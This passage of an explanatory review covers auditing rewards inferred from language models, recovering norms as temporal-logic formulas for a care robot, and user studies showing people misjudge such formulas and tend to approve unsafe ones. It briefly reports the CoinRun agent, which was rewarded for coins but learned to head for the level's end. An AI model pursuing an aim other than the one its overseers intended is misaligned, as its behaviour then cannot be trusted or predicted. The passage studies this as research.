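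Two other parts of the audit are more informative. The first inserts irrelevant keywords into prompts. A sound reward should become less certain, while one that relies on a shortcut becomes overconfident. Like Ward and colleagues' test, this checks the response to a change, but it examines the inferred reward rather than the model. The second part trains the original model on the inferred reward and compares the result with training on the true reward. Bou and colleagues report similar reductions in toxicity from both, and also applied the framework to training for helpfulness. They describe the framework as a way to verify what language models "are truly trying to achieve".

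An inferred reward that reproduces the effects of training may still not be the training reward, because two rewards can produce models that behave similarly on the test prompts and differently on others. Even perfect recovery of the training reward would not reveal the model's own aim, which can differ from that reward. The first CoinRun agent was rewarded for collecting coins but learned to head for the end of the level, so a method that correctly recovered "collect the coin" from its training would have been wrong about the agent's aim.

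### Checking a formula and contesting it

An explicit formula for the norm has advantages even if it isn't the demonstrator's reason. Engineers can automatically test whether a recorded run complies with it and check whether a plan would ever break it. People can also read and correct it.

A robot that plans from a formula can also use it to justify what it does. Suppose a care robot learns from recordings of nurses to stop giving care when a patient refuses it. If the patient asks why it stopped, the robot can cite the refusal and the rule. That answer accurately gives the robot's own reason, even if the nurses had stopped because their shift was over. The patient can then object to the rule without having to work out what the nurses were thinking. If the robot instead claimed to be doing what the nurses wanted, its evidence might not support that claim.

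These benefits require people to understand what a formula permits, and researchers have rarely checked whether they do. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal-logic formulas were interpretable. None had tested this on anyone other than its own authors.

They therefore ran an experiment with 62 people, some of whom had experience with formal logic. Each participant saw 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid, each with a formula that restricted how the blue team could move. The formulas were in signal temporal logic, which adds exact times and quantities to LTL. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the formula would win, some such plan would lose, or no plan could satisfy it. A nurse or a regulator would have to make a similar judgment about an inferred norm.

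On average, participants were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would score 33%, but answering "valid" every time would score about 50%, because half of the formulas were valid. Participants leaned towards approving formulas. They were usually right about valid ones and usually wrong about those that allowed the blue team to lose, which are the cases that matter most for safety.

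Other ways of presenting the rules made no significant difference. Some participants saw an English translation or a decision tree for a given case. People preferred the English version but were no more accurate with it. Experience with formal methods helped a little, but the 13 experienced participants were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

A follow-up study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tested whether people judge formulas more accurately if they have to work through examples. Its 55 participants had two possible answers, valid or invalid. One group simply answered. The other two had to draw three winning runs before calling a formula valid, or one losing run before calling it invalid, and one of these groups also received feedback on whether its runs satisfied the formula. The group that simply answered scored 62%, the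 group that drew runs without feedback 66%, and the group with feedback 67%. All three did better than the 50% expected from guessing, but the differences between them were not significant.

The formulas had 17 to 49 symbols in the earlier study and 43 to 97 in the later one, while "never walk on the lawn" has three and the consent norm has 15. People can probably judge the shortest norms much more reliably, although Siu and colleagues found no significant effect of length within the range they tested. But realistic norms are unlikely to stay short, because each exception adds symbols.

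How well people do also depends on the task. Asking whether an agent ever does something is easier than working out everything a formula would allow. Siu and colleagues reanalysed data from *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), in which students and researchers with some training in LTL judged whether a given run satisfied a formula. These participants did better than the capture-the-flag players, but they too found mismatches harder to recognise than matches. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people without training in logic used an interface to ask questions about an agent's behaviour in a form of LTL. They could understand the output, although some had trouble with the constraints.

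This suggests having people judge runs and leaving the formulas to the learner. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) presents a method in which the user only labels runs and, when able, answers questions in ordinary language. Each label eliminates every candidate formula inconsistent with it. If each label halved the remaining candidates, 20 labels would reduce a million candidates to one.

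For the care robot, one candidate might be the full consent norm, and another might allow care only at the step right after a signal of consent. The learner could show the patient a run in which the patient consents, then stays silent for three steps while the robot continues to give care. If the patient finds this acceptable, they have rejected the narrower rule without reading either formula. The answer shows what the patient will accept from the robot, even if the nurses' reasons remain unknown.
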